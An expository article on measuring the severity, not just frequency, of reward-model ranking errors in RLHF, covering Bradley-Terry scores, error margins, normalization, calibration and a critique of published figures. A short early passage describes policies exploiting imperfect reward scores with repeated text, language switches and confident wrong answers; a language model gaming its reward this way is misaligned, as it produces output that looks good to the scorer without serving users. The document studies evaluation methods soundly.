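# Measuring how severe a reward model's ranking errors are, not only how frequent

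## What does a reward model do, and what is a ranking error?

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with a modified output, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score, meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use the scores to choose among a language model's outputs and to train the language model further. They do this mostly within reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for goals that nobody can write down as an exact rule, such as summarizing faithfully or refusing tactfully. People can usually say which of two responses they prefer, and a reward model learns from a limited number of these choices to score responses that no person has looked at.

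The usual test of a reward model measures how often the model puts two responses in the wrong order, but not how severe each error is. Severity matters because selection and training both favor the responses with the highest scores, so a single bad response with a very high score can do more damage than many small ranking errors.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), one of the early applications to language models, describes the procedure. The researchers collected pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked people to pick the better summary in each pair. They trained a reward model to predict those picks. They then used its output as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusted the language model that wrote the summaries. The language model that produces responses and learns from the scores is called the policy, and its version before this training is the base policy.

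### From comparisons to scores

Annotators typically see a prompt with two responses and say which is better. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that some projects also let them declare a tie, mark the strength of their preference on a graded scale, or rank four or more responses at once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, notes that the most common practice is to discard this extra detail before training and keep only the direction of the preference. The training data is then a list of triples, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. This format doesn't distinguish a pair in which one answer is slightly smoother from a pair in which one answer is dangerously false.

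The labels are also relative and fallible. The chosen response only has to be better than its rival, so both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators work under time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is false. Annotators also disagree with one another, which limits the attainable accuracy on several older test sets to between 60 and 70%, according to Lambert and colleagues.

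To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It gives every response a score $r$ and sets the probability that response A beats response B to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

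Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. A score of 22 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly calls the reward model a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

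Fitting the model is then a standard statistical exercise. Developers take an existing language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

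averaged over all pairs in the data. When the two scores are equal the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. Nothing in the formula asks for any particular score. It asks only that the chosen response come out ahead, preferably by a wide margin.

### Selecting and training with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy draws N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it. The policy does not change either; the gain comes from using more computation on each answer. Rejection sampling also trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring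 responses.

Reinforcement learning makes more use of the reward model's scores. The policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Lambert presents the basic update as a product of two parts: the direction to move the weights to make a response more likely, and a number for how good that response was, usually its score relative to an average. In this basic form, the size of a score matters as well as its rank, because a response far above the average changes the policy more than one slightly above it.

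A policy that trains on an imperfect score for long enough tends to find text that scores well without being good. Lambert lists some of the symptoms: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. Most developers therefore add a KL penalty (the letters stand for Kullback and Leibler, who gave their names to the underlying measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). During training, the reward for a response becomes

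$$\text{score} - \lambda \times \text{distance from the base policy}.$$

The distance is small while the policy still writes much as it did before training. It grows quickly when the policy puts a lot of probability on text that the base policy would almost never have produced. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. The policy can still move to strange outputs, but only where the score is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

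### Ranking errors and ranking accuracy

The natural way to test a reward model before relying on it for either purpose is to hold back some of the labelled pairs from training and see whether the model's scores agree with the labels.

Let $S$ be a test set of triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$ in which $y^+$ is the better response. The reward model makes a ranking error on a triple when it gives the worse response the higher score:

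$$r(x,y^-) > r(x,y^+).$$

Ranking accuracy is the share of triples on which the chosen response comes out ahead,

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. The error rate is one minus the accuracy, leaving aside exact ties, which are rare when scores have many decimal places. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a slightly more general version with several rejected responses per prompt, in which the model gets credit only if the chosen response outscores every one of them.

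Accuracy became the standard measure largely because, as Shang and colleagues explain, it does not require access to the true reward, the quality that the scores should track. Measuring the average distance between score and true quality would require a true quality value for every response, and for most open-ended tasks no such value exists. Preference labels are available, and annotators can supply more. Accuracy also avoids the problem of the scores' arbitrary zero point, since it depends only on which of two responses to the same prompt has the higher score.

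RewardBench, released by Lambert and colleagues in 2024, is a typical test set for reward models. Its core has 2,985 triples in four sections: 358 for ordinary chat, 456 for harder chat with trick questions and near-miss answers, 740 for safety and 1,431 for reasoning. Many of the labels have a firmer basis than taste. In the coding part, for example, the chosen response is correct code and the rejected one contains a bug. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and a higher score for the chosen one counts as a win. The result is the percentage of wins, with random guessing at 50%. The best open model in the 2024 paper reached 96.9% on ordinary chat and 76.8% on hard chat. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), built from 1,865 mostly new prompts, is harder because most of its sections offer one right response among four, so guessing yields only 25%. It still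 mostly counts right and wrong orderings, although in one section, on questions with several correct answers, the result also depends on the distances between scores.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes a theoretical argument that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, because any score that rises whenever true reward rises will work for optimization. This is clearly right for best-of-N with a perfect ranking, where the response with the top score is the best one available. It is less clear with a KL penalty, even if the ranking is perfect, because the size of a score determines how much drift it can offset. No reward model in use ranks perfectly, and the argument does not establish how much harm each ranking error does.

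### One pair, two very different mistakes

Suppose a test set contains a prompt with a good response and a bad one. One reward model scores the good response 2.0 and the bad one 2.1. Another scores them 2.0 and 22.0. Both models rank the bad response higher, and this counts as one error in each model's accuracy.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first pair of scores implies a 52% probability that an annotator would choose the bad response. The second pair implies odds of roughly 485 million to one that the annotator would choose it. Accuracy is the same for both pairs, but the training loss is 0.74 for the first and 20.0 for the second.

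The difference matters when the reward models are used. If the policy draws only these two responses, best-of-N returns the bad one under both models. If it also draws a good response that scores 5.0, best-of-N returns that response under the first model, but still returns the bad one under the second unless another response scores above 22.0. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward a bad response that scores 2.1 about as strongly as toward the good response in the pair. It pushes far more strongly toward one that scores 22.0, and that score can outweigh the penalty for moving much further from the base policy. A 10% error rate on a test set the size of RewardBench means about 300 ranking errors, and accuracy would be 90% whether all of them were of the first kind or the second.

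How badly did the second model do, then? The question has two meanings, and much of the confusion in this area comes from running them together. One concerns the scores. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, define the error margin of a ranking error as the score of the worse response minus the score of the better one,

$$\text{error margin} = r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+),$$

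which is 0.1 for the first model above and 20.0 for the second. Evaluators can summarize these margins over a whole test set, for instance by their mean. The other meaning concerns the responses. Write $r^*$ for the true reward. The quality gap is

$$\text{quality gap} = r^*(x,y^+) - r^*(x,y^-),$$

or how much worse the response with the higher score really is. It belongs to the pair and is the same for both models, whatever scores they give.

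The margin of a ranking error doesn't determine how much the error harms a user, and the harm doesn't determine the margin. Suppose two correct answers differ by one misspelled word, and a reward model scores the misspelled one 20 points higher. The margin is enormous, but a user who receives that answer loses almost nothing. Now suppose the model compares two answers about the safe dose of a painkiller, one of which gives a dose ten times too high. If it scores the dangerous answer 0.1 points higher, the error is very mild by its margin, but anyone who acts on that answer may die.

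Even a well-fitted Bradley-Terry model does not guarantee that big differences in quality get big score differences. As *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states, the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a human rater will prefer one response to the other. It therefore measures how reliably people choose one response, not how much better that response is. If 99 of 100 raters pick the answer without the spelling mistake, the ideal score difference is 4.6. If a false medical claim is subtle enough that only 60 of 100 raters pick the accurate answer, the ideal difference is 0.4. A model that reproduced human choices perfectly would separate the trivial pair by more than ten times as much as the serious one.

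Closeness in score is easy to confuse with closeness in quality. Afsharrad and colleagues' reward model makes only small-margin errors on RewardBench, and they conclude that it errs on "genuinely ambiguous cases". The small margins show that the scores were close. Concluding that the responses were also close in quality requires separate evidence, because a rejected response in this test set may be code that does not work.

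RewardBench contains pairs with different gaps. Some of its chat pairs come from MT Bench, an older collection whose responses are rated from 1 to 10. In the easy subset, the chosen response has a rating of 10 and the rejected one a rating of 1. In the hard subset, the chosen response has a rating of 7 or 8 and the rejected one a rating of 5 or 6. A ranking error in either subset counts as one lost pair. An evaluator can compute the margin of that error from just the two scores the reward model has already produced. Measuring the gap requires information from outside the model, such as these ratings, labels that record how much better one response is, or a second scorer that the evaluator has reason to trust.

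## How is the size of a ranking error measured?

The error margin exists only for pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines a signed margin for every pair, the score of the better response minus the score of the worse one:

$$d = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

Ranking accuracy uses only the sign of $d$, which makes it simple and statistically stable, as Li notes.

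The error margin of Afsharrad and colleagues, written $m$ below, is $-d$ wherever $d$ is negative. On a test set the size of RewardBench, a typical model has several hundred values of $m$. Comparing two models means comparing two such lists, and most of the difficulty is in summarizing them.

### Summarizing the margins

Suppose a test set has $n$ pairs and the model makes $k$ errors, with margins $m_1, \dots, m_k$. The mean margin is the average of these $k$ numbers, and the maximum is the largest. A quantile is the margin that a given share of the errors do not exceed, such as half for the median or 99% for the 99th percentile. All of these measures use only the errors.

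Two other summaries take every test pair into account. The exceedance rate at a threshold $t$, written $E(t)$, is the share of all $n$ pairs that are errors with a margin above $t$. At a threshold of zero it equals the error rate. Total violation per pair is the sum of the margins divided by the number of pairs, which is the same as the error rate times the mean margin:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i = \frac{k}{n} \times \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i.$$

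Suppose two reward models are tested on the same 1,000 pairs and each makes 100 errors. All of model A's errors have a margin of 0.2. Model B has 98 errors with a margin of 0.2 and two with a margin of 20.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Median margin | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 95th percentile of margins | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 99th percentile of margins | 0.2 | 20 |
| Mean margin | 0.2 | 0.596 |
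| Maximum margin | 0.2 | 20 |
| Exceedance rate at 1 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Total violation per pair | 0.02 | 0.0596 |

The models would look identical to an evaluator who reported only the error rate, the median and the 95th percentile. A quantile reflects severe errors only when they make up a large enough share of all errors, and that share is easy to misjudge. With a 10% error rate, for example, only one pair in a thousand has an error above the 99th percentile.

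The mean distinguishes the two models but doesn't show why they differ. A model with 100 errors of 0.596 each would have no severe errors but the same mean as model B, which has no errors close to 0.596.

The mean error margin can also rise when a model improves, because it divides by the number of errors. Suppose a developer improves model B so that it ranks 50 of its small-error pairs correctly. The remaining 50 errors have margins that sum to 49.6, so the mean rises from 0.596 to 0.992. Similarly, a quantile can fall when a model gets worse. If the original model B made another 100 errors of 0.2, its 99th percentile would drop from 20 to 0.2. A mean or quantile of the error margins should therefore be reported with the error rate.

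The maximum reflects model B's two large errors, but it would be the same if there were one or a hundred. It depends on a single pair, so it is a very uncertain guide to the errors a larger test set would contain. If that pair is mislabeled, a correct and confident judgment is counted as the worst error in the test. Reading the pair is usually more informative than reporting its margin.

Exceedance rates avoid the problem with the denominator. Model B's rate at a threshold of 1 is 0.2% both before and after the improvement, because the small errors were never counted. Their weakness is the threshold. At 0.1, both models have a rate of 10%, and at 1, an error of 1.1 counts as much as an error of 20. An evaluator who picks the threshold after seeing the results can often make either of two models look better. Reporting the rate at several thresholds fixed in advance, or plotting the whole curve,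 mostly prevents this.

Total violation falls whenever an error shrinks or disappears, as a single measure of ranking error should. It drops from 0.0596 to 0.0496 in the improved model B. But it counts one large error the same as many small errors that add up to the same amount. In 1,000 pairs, one error of 20 gives a total violation of 0.02, and so do model A's hundred errors of 0.2. Whether those two cases are equally bad depends on how the scores are used, which the formula doesn't take into account.

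Total violation and the exceedance rate are closely related:

$$V = \int_0^\infty E(t)\,dt.$$

An error with margin $m$ counts toward the exceedance rate at every threshold from 0 up to $m$, so it adds $m/n$ to the area under the curve. For model B, the curve is at 10% up to a threshold of 0.2 and at 0.2% from there to 20. The areas under these two parts are 0.02 and 0.0396. Two errors in a thousand pairs account for about two thirds of the total area, which can be seen from the curve but not from the total alone.

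### Averages over all pairs, and averages without the extremes

Li summarizes margin size as the mean signed margin over the whole test set. This is a poor measure of error severity because correct pairs can cancel the errors. Suppose models A and B both rank their other 900 pairs correctly, each with a margin of 3 points. Their mean signed margins are 2.68 and 2.64, so two errors of 20 points lower the mean by only about 1.5%.

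The average Bradley-Terry loss on the test pairs, which developers usually compute already, is more sensitive to the size of errors. The loss for a badly wrong pair almost equals the error margin, but for a margin of 0.2 it is 0.80. Correctly ranked pairs also add to the average. A high average loss may therefore come from a few severe errors or from many pairs with nearly equal scores.

The evaluation metrics in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) include accuracy and the distribution of signed margins over all test pairs. This distribution covers both errors and correct rankings, and every summary above can be computed from it except the reading of individual pairs, which depends on their labels.

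Li warns that margins can be heavy-tailed when the scores come from a language model's log-probabilities, because rare words or very improbable sequences produce extreme values. Li suggests clipping, robust means, bootstrap confidence intervals, or reporting the full distribution. These remedies are not interchangeable for measuring severity, because clipping margins or dropping the largest errors steadies the estimate by shrinking or removing the errors the evaluator set out to find. Clipping every margin at 2 lowers model B's mean from 0.596 to 0.236, and dropping the largest 5% of its errors lowers it to 0.2, the same as model A's.

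One statistical reason to want steadiness is that the mean can take more pairs to estimate when margins range widely. Li derives a number of independently drawn pairs that is enough to estimate the mean signed margin to a given precision, and it grows with the square of the margins' range. If the range is 2 points wide, 738 pairs are enough to come within 0.1 of the true mean with 95% confidence. If margins range from −20 to 20, the same formula gives about 295,000 pairs. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many real distributions need far fewer. Still, a mean margin from a few hundred errors can depend heavily on which rare pairs are in the test set.

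### An experiment with two reward models

Afsharrad and colleagues used error margins to compare two ways of training a reward model. They trained two models from the same version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators rated on a seven-level scale how strongly they preferred one response to another. One model used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which uses only the direction of each preference, and the other used an ordinal loss, which also uses its strength. They then ran both models on RewardBench and collected the margins of the wrongly ranked pairs.

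| | Plain Bradley-Terry | Ordinal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 433 | 282 |
| Mean error margin | 3.827 | 0.501 |
| Largest error margin | about 20 | about 2.5 |

The ordinal model made 35% fewer errors than the plain model, and its mean margin was 87% smaller. In the histograms, the plain model's margins peak near zero, but a substantial number lie between 2 and 10. Nearly all of the ordinal model's margins are below 2.5.

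Total violation combines the two improvements. On RewardBench's 2,985 pairs it comes to about 0.555 per pair for the plain model and 0.047 for the ordinal one, a fall by a factor of 11.7. Because total violation is a product, the fall splits exactly into a part due to frequency and a part due to severity:

$$\frac{433 \times 3.827}{282 \times 0.501} = \underbrace{\frac{433}{282}}_{1.5} \times \underbrace{\frac{3.827}{0.501}}_{7.6} \approx 11.7.$$

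By these figures, the models differ mostly in the size of their errors, and comparing their accuracy would not have shown this.

Afsharrad and colleagues describe the plain model's margins as heavy-tailed, which strictly means that the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Their figures do not establish this. If 433 margins came from an exponential distribution with a mean of 3.827, the largest would average about 25, more than the 20 they observed. The largest margin is also about five times the mean in both models, so the ordinal model's errors could have much the same distribution as the plain model's on a smaller scale. Comparing the two models' margins also assumes that a point means the same in both models' scores.

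### The error counts and the accuracy table disagree

The count of 282 errors does not fit the accuracy that the same paper reports for an ordinal model with the same base model, training data and loss. Multiplying the error rate in each section of RewardBench by the number of pairs in that section, then adding the results, gives a much higher total.

| RewardBench section | Pairs | Reported accuracy | Implied errors |
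|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 94.1% | 21.1 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 72.8% | 124.0 |
| Safety | 740 | 89.7% | 76.2 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 80.4% | 280.5 |
| Total | 2,985 | | 501.8 |

The section sizes are not in doubt: *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) lists the same four numbers as Lambert and colleagues.

RewardBench's official Reasoning score gives mathematics and code equal weight, although there are 447 mathematics pairs and 984 code pairs. An accuracy of 80.4% could therefore mean anywhere from 175 errors, if all were in mathematics, to 386, if all were in code. The total number of errors would lie between roughly 400 and 600, still well above 282. The model would have to rank about 96% of the Reasoning pairs correctly for the total to be 282.

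A different training checkpoint or a partial test set might explain the gap, but the paper describes the margin analysis as covering the full RewardBench test set and does not address the discrepancy. Its accuracy tables omit the plain Bradley-Terry model, so the figure of 433 cannot be checked in the same way.

This affects the claim about frequency most. If the plain model made 433 errors and the ordinal model made about 500, the ordinal model was less accurate, and the 35% improvement was actually a decline. The claim about severity is affected less, because with 400 to 600 errors and the same mean margin of 0.501, total violation would still be five to eight times lower than the plain model's. But the mean presumably comes from the same list of errors as the count, so it is also somewhat uncertain until someone explains the count.

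Even with the counts settled, the experiment would be narrow. Afsharrad and colleagues compared accuracy across three base models and two datasets, but they report error margins for only one pair of models, with a single random seed. They also tested three simpler methods that use preference strength but don't report error margins for them, so it is unclear whether the smaller margins come from the ordinal loss in particular or would appear with any method that uses the strength labels.

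Afsharrad and colleagues say that small error margins are critical for reinforcement learning because confident errors can badly mislead a policy. The inference is reasonable, but they did not train a policy on either model. The effect of an error on training also depends on more than its margin. Shang and colleagues argue that some wrong rankings are harmless to a policy during training and that others even help it.

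## When is an error margin large, and can two models be compared by it?

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by five makes every error margin five times larger without changing any rankings. In the earlier example, model A made 100 errors of 0.2 points each. Multiplying its scores by five raises its mean error margin to 1.0, above the 0.596 of model B, whose errors include two of 20 points. Comparing margins across models therefore only makes sense if a point means the same thing in each.

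In principle, the Bradley-Terry formula gives score differences a fixed meaning, because the difference between two responses' scores is the log odds that an annotator prefers the first to the second. If 88% of annotators prefer one response, the training loss is lowest when that response leads by about 2 points. A lead of 10 would raise the loss, because each annotator in the other 12% would add about 10 to it. The scale is only fixed this way while some of the training labels disagree with the model's ranking.

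### Why scores can keep growing

Afsharrad and colleagues prove what happens when nothing contradicts it. Their ordinal loss compares the score difference of a pair with a set of learned thresholds. For the seven preference levels in HelpSteer2 there are six thresholds, which cut the number line into seven intervals, one for each level. Suppose that the score difference of every training pair lies inside the interval for its label. Then, for any $c > 1$, multiplying all scores $r$ and thresholds $\zeta$ by $c$ lowers the loss:

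$$\mathcal{L}(c\,r,\; c\,\zeta) < \mathcal{L}(r, \zeta), \qquad \mathcal{L}(c\,r,\; c\,\zeta) \to 0 \text{ as } c \to \infty.$$

When every difference is in the correct interval, increasing the scale $c$ moves each one further from the thresholds on either side of it, so the model gives the correct label a probability closer to 1. Training therefore has no best solution at any finite scale. A pair in the wrong interval favors a smaller scale, because its loss grows roughly in proportion to $c$.

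The same argument applies to the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which in effect has a single threshold fixed at zero. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling every lead lowers the loss on every pair. For a pair whose lead grows from 2 points to 4, the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.02. A large model that sees the same few thousand pairs many times can come close to ranking them all correctly. Afsharrad and colleagues trained their model for eight passes over the data.

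Their remedy is to add a penalty on the size of the thresholds, $\lambda \sum_k \zeta_k^2$, to the loss. This indirectly limits the scores too, because a score difference far beyond the thresholds fits poorly with any pair that annotators labeled as close. In their experiments without the penalty, the scores of chosen and rejected responses kept moving apart throughout training. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 1, the scores on held-out data settled at about 0 to 2 for chosen responses and −1 to −2 for rejected ones.

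### How much of the 87% fall is only scale?

The ordinal model whose mean error margin was 87% smaller than the plain model's had this penalty, while the plain model has no learned thresholds to penalize. Part of the difference may therefore come from a smaller scale rather than milder errors. The size of the ordinal model's margins also depends on $\lambda$, which Afsharrad and colleagues tuned separately for each base model and dataset, mostly between 0.1 and 5.

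One simple check is to divide each model's mean error margin by the mean margin of the pairs it ranks correctly:

$$R = \frac{\text{mean margin of errors}}{\text{mean margin of correct pairs}}.$$

If the two models differed only in scale, $R$ would be the same for both. Afsharrad and colleagues don't report the margins of correct pairs for these two models, so we can't tell from their paper whether it is. If the ordinal model separates correct pairs by 2.5 points on average, which would be consistent with the held-out scores above, its $R$ is 0.20. If the plain model separated correct pairs by 19 points, its $R$ would also be 0.20, and the whole improvement would come from scale. If it separated them by 8 points, its $R$ would be 0.48, and its errors would be 2.4 times as severe as the ordinal model's, rather than 7.6 times.

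Another of their experiments suggests that ordinal training differs from its rivals in more than the scale of its scores. They took three reward models trained with simpler ways of using preference strength, froze them, and then fitted thresholds to their score differences. If these models' scores had differed from the ordinal model's only in scale, the fitted thresholds could have corrected for that and given similar predictions. But the ordinal model predicted the strength of preference to within one level on 72.5% of test pairs, compared with 48.7% for the best of the other three. The comparison is weak, because two of the three predicted the exact level less often than the 14% expected from random guessing among seven levels. It also left out the plain Bradley-Terry model.

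### Dividing out the scale

The ratio $R$ is one of several ways to make margins comparable. Another uses the spread of the scores that the reward model gives to the policy's own responses. An evaluator draws several responses to each prompt, finds the variance of their scores within each prompt, averages over prompts and takes the square root:

$$\tilde m = \frac{m}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_x \operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]},$$

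where $\pi$ is the policy. A normalized margin of 3 means that the worse response leads by three times the typical variation among the responses the policy actually writes. This is close to what matters in use, since selection and training both compare such responses with each other. The drawback is that $s$ belongs to the policy as much as to the reward model. As training makes the policy's responses more alike, $s$ shrinks and the same error looks worse. And if a few samples have extreme scores, they inflate $s$ and make all the errors look milder, including the ones that produced those scores.

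Dividing by the margin of correct pairs requires no new samples, but it makes the result depend on how easy the test set is. Adding a thousand pairs that each set a good answer against gibberish would raise the denominator and lower $R$ without changing any of the errors.

Ranks remove the scale completely. The evaluator draws $K$ responses to the prompt and replaces each score with the share of those responses that it beats:

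$$u(y) = \frac{1}{K}\,\#\{j : r(x,y_j) < r(x,y)\}, \qquad m_{\text{rank}} = u(y^-) - u(y^+).$$

The rank margin is the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. This suits best-of-N, which uses only the order, but it discards most of the information about severity. If the highest score among the $K$ responses is 5, a bad response gets the same rank whether it scores 5.1 or 22. Ranks can also exaggerate an error where scores are crowded. If 30 of 100 responses score between 2.0 and 2.1, an error of 0.1 becomes a rank margin of 0.3.

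The last option is to convert the margin to $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the model implicitly gives to the wrong answer. The table applies every option except ranks to models A and B, whose correct pairs have a margin of 3. It assumes a within-prompt spread of 2 points before rescaling.

| | Model A | Model A, scores × 5 | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error margin | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.596 |
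| Divided by spread on policy samples | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.298 |
| Divided by mean margin of correct pairs | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.199 |
| Mean probability given to the wrong answer | 55% | 73% | 56% |

Both divisions give the same result for model A and its rescaled copy, as they should, and still show that model B's errors are larger on average. The probability changes with the scale and doesn't show this difference, because it cannot exceed 100% and model B's two severe errors barely raise it. A margin of 10 already corresponds to 99.995%, so a margin of 20 can add almost nothing.

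No normalization is right for every purpose. For example, the raw scale of the rewards matters in training with a KL penalty, unless the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ changes in proportion.

### Is a margin of 3.8 really 98% confidence?

Under Bradley-Terry, the plain model's mean error margin of about 3.8 corresponds to 98% confidence in the wrong answer. The ordinal model also gives some probability to a tie, so its mean error margin of 0.5 converts a little differently. Leaving ties aside, it corresponds to between 62% and 73% confidence, depending on the thresholds.

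These percentages describe how often the model should be right only if it is calibrated. In a calibrated model, among all pairs where one response gets a probability of 98%, that response is the better one 98% of the time. This puts a limit on large errors. If the scores of a pair differ by $t$ points, a calibrated model ranks the pair wrongly with probability $\sigma(-t)$, so its exceedance rate can be no higher than that:

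$$E(t) \le \sigma(-t).$$

The limit is 0.7% of all pairs at a margin of 5, about one pair in 22,000 at 10, and one in 485 million at 20. The plain model had an error of about 20 points in a test set of 2,985 pairs.

A similar limit applies to total violation per pair. In a calibrated model, a pair with a score difference of $t$ contributes $t\,\sigma(-t)$ on average, which is at most 0.278, reached at $t \approx 1.28$. A calibrated model therefore can't have a total violation per pair much above 0.278 on a large test set, however hard the pairs are. The plain model's total violation per pair was 0.555, about twice this limit.

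The plain model is badly overconfident on RewardBench. Even if its reported count of 433 errors is somewhat off, it would have to make fewer than 218 errors with the same mean margin to get under the limit. If the only cause is too wide a scale, its scores would need to shrink by about half or more. Its mean error margin would then be at most 1.92, and the fall to the ordinal model's 0.501 would be at most 74%, assuming the ordinal model's scale is right. But the overconfidence could also come from a minority of pairs on which the model is wildly wrong, in which case shrinking all the scores would be the wrong correction. Comparing $R$ between the models would help distinguish these two causes.

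### Calibration error can miss severe errors

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts pairs into bins by the model's confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of pairs the model ranked correctly:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share correct in bin } b - \text{mean confidence in bin } b\,\big|.$$

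Calibration error is an average over all pairs, so a few severe errors hardly affect it and can even lower it. Model A has a calibration error of 0.098, and model B, with two errors of 20 points, has 0.095. Both models give about 95% confidence to their 900 correct pairs, so they are slightly underconfident on those pairs. Model B's two severe errors fall in the same bin and bring its share of correct rankings a little closer to 95%.

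Log loss, the average Bradley-Terry loss on the test pairs, differs in the right direction, at 0.124 for model A and 0.162 for model B.

Log loss can also put two models on a common scale. Before comparing margins, the evaluator multiplies each model's scores by the constant that gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of labeled pairs. The best constant is 1.81 for model A, 0.36 for its rescaled copy and 1.32 for model B. After this correction, the mean error margins are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.78. Because each model gets only one constant, the method cannot correct a model that is well calibrated on ordinary pairs but wildly overconfident on a few. Model B's constant is smaller than model A's only because of two pairs in a thousand, and those two pairs shrink all of its other margins.

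Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. They converted the scores of the four responses to each prompt into probabilities of being the best one, then computed the calibration error over all these probabilities. Their formula divides a response's score by the sum of the four scores. This gives Bradley-Terry probabilities only if "score" means the exponential of the model's output, since the raw outputs can be negative.

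Thies and colleagues found that well-calibrated models also tend to be accurate. The correlation was strongest for the Focus section, which tests whether responses stay on topic, and for Safety, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that in those last two areas a small slip makes a response completely wrong, so a model's confidence is a weaker sign of whether it is right.

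Some of this correlation is probably built into the measure. A model whose rewards have a very large scale gives a probability of nearly 1 to its highest-scored response and nearly 0 to the others. Its calibration error in this test is then half its error rate. Ranking such models by calibration is therefore the same as ranking them by accuracy, and adds no information about severity.

### Do errors happen mostly at low confidence?

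If reward models made almost all their errors at low confidence, severe errors would be a minor concern. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, found a pattern of this kind. They used a different sort of reward model, a language model that reads both responses together and answers "A" or "B". Its confidence is the size of the log odds between the two answers,

$$c = \left|\log \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}\right|,$$

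which is the counterpart of a Bradley-Terry score difference. On a set of preference pairs that they also used for training, the wrong answers were concentrated at low values of $c$, and accuracy rised steadily with confidence. The same held for separate sets of coding and mathematics pairs.

They built a system on this observation. It accepts the model's immediate answer if $c$ is at least 5, which corresponds to more than 99.3% confidence. Otherwise, the model writes a short reflection and answers again. They also tested a version that reflects on every pair.

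| Benchmark | Reflects only if $c < 5$ | Always reflects |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| RM-Bench | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| JudgeBench | 69.1% | 71.6% |

The two versions treat pairs below the threshold the same way, so the difference between them must come from pairs where the model was more than 99.3% confident. On RM-Bench, reflecting on those pairs raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, so at least roughly 2.3% of all pairs were errors with a margin above 5. A calibrated model would make such errors on at most 0.7% of pairs. Errors can be concentrated at low confidence and still be several times more common at high confidence than they would be in a calibrated model.

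The finding also may not apply to models that score each response separately. Zhu and colleagues measured the confidence of a model that sees both responses at once. The plain Bradley-Terry model of Afsharrad and colleagues scores responses separately, and many of its errors had margins between 2 and 10.

### Errors whose score intervals do not overlap

A score difference reflects how strongly a model prefers one response, but not how much its training data supports that preference. Two responses unlike anything in the training data may get very different scores largely by chance. Some reward models therefore also estimate an uncertainty $u$ for each response's score $r$, and give an interval from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$, where the constant $\beta$ scales the interval's width.

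*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such models, counts a ranking as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The confident false rate is the share of all test pairs that are both confident and wrong. In terms of the error margin, a pair counts if

$$m > \beta\,\big(u(x,y^+) + u(x,y^-)\big).$$

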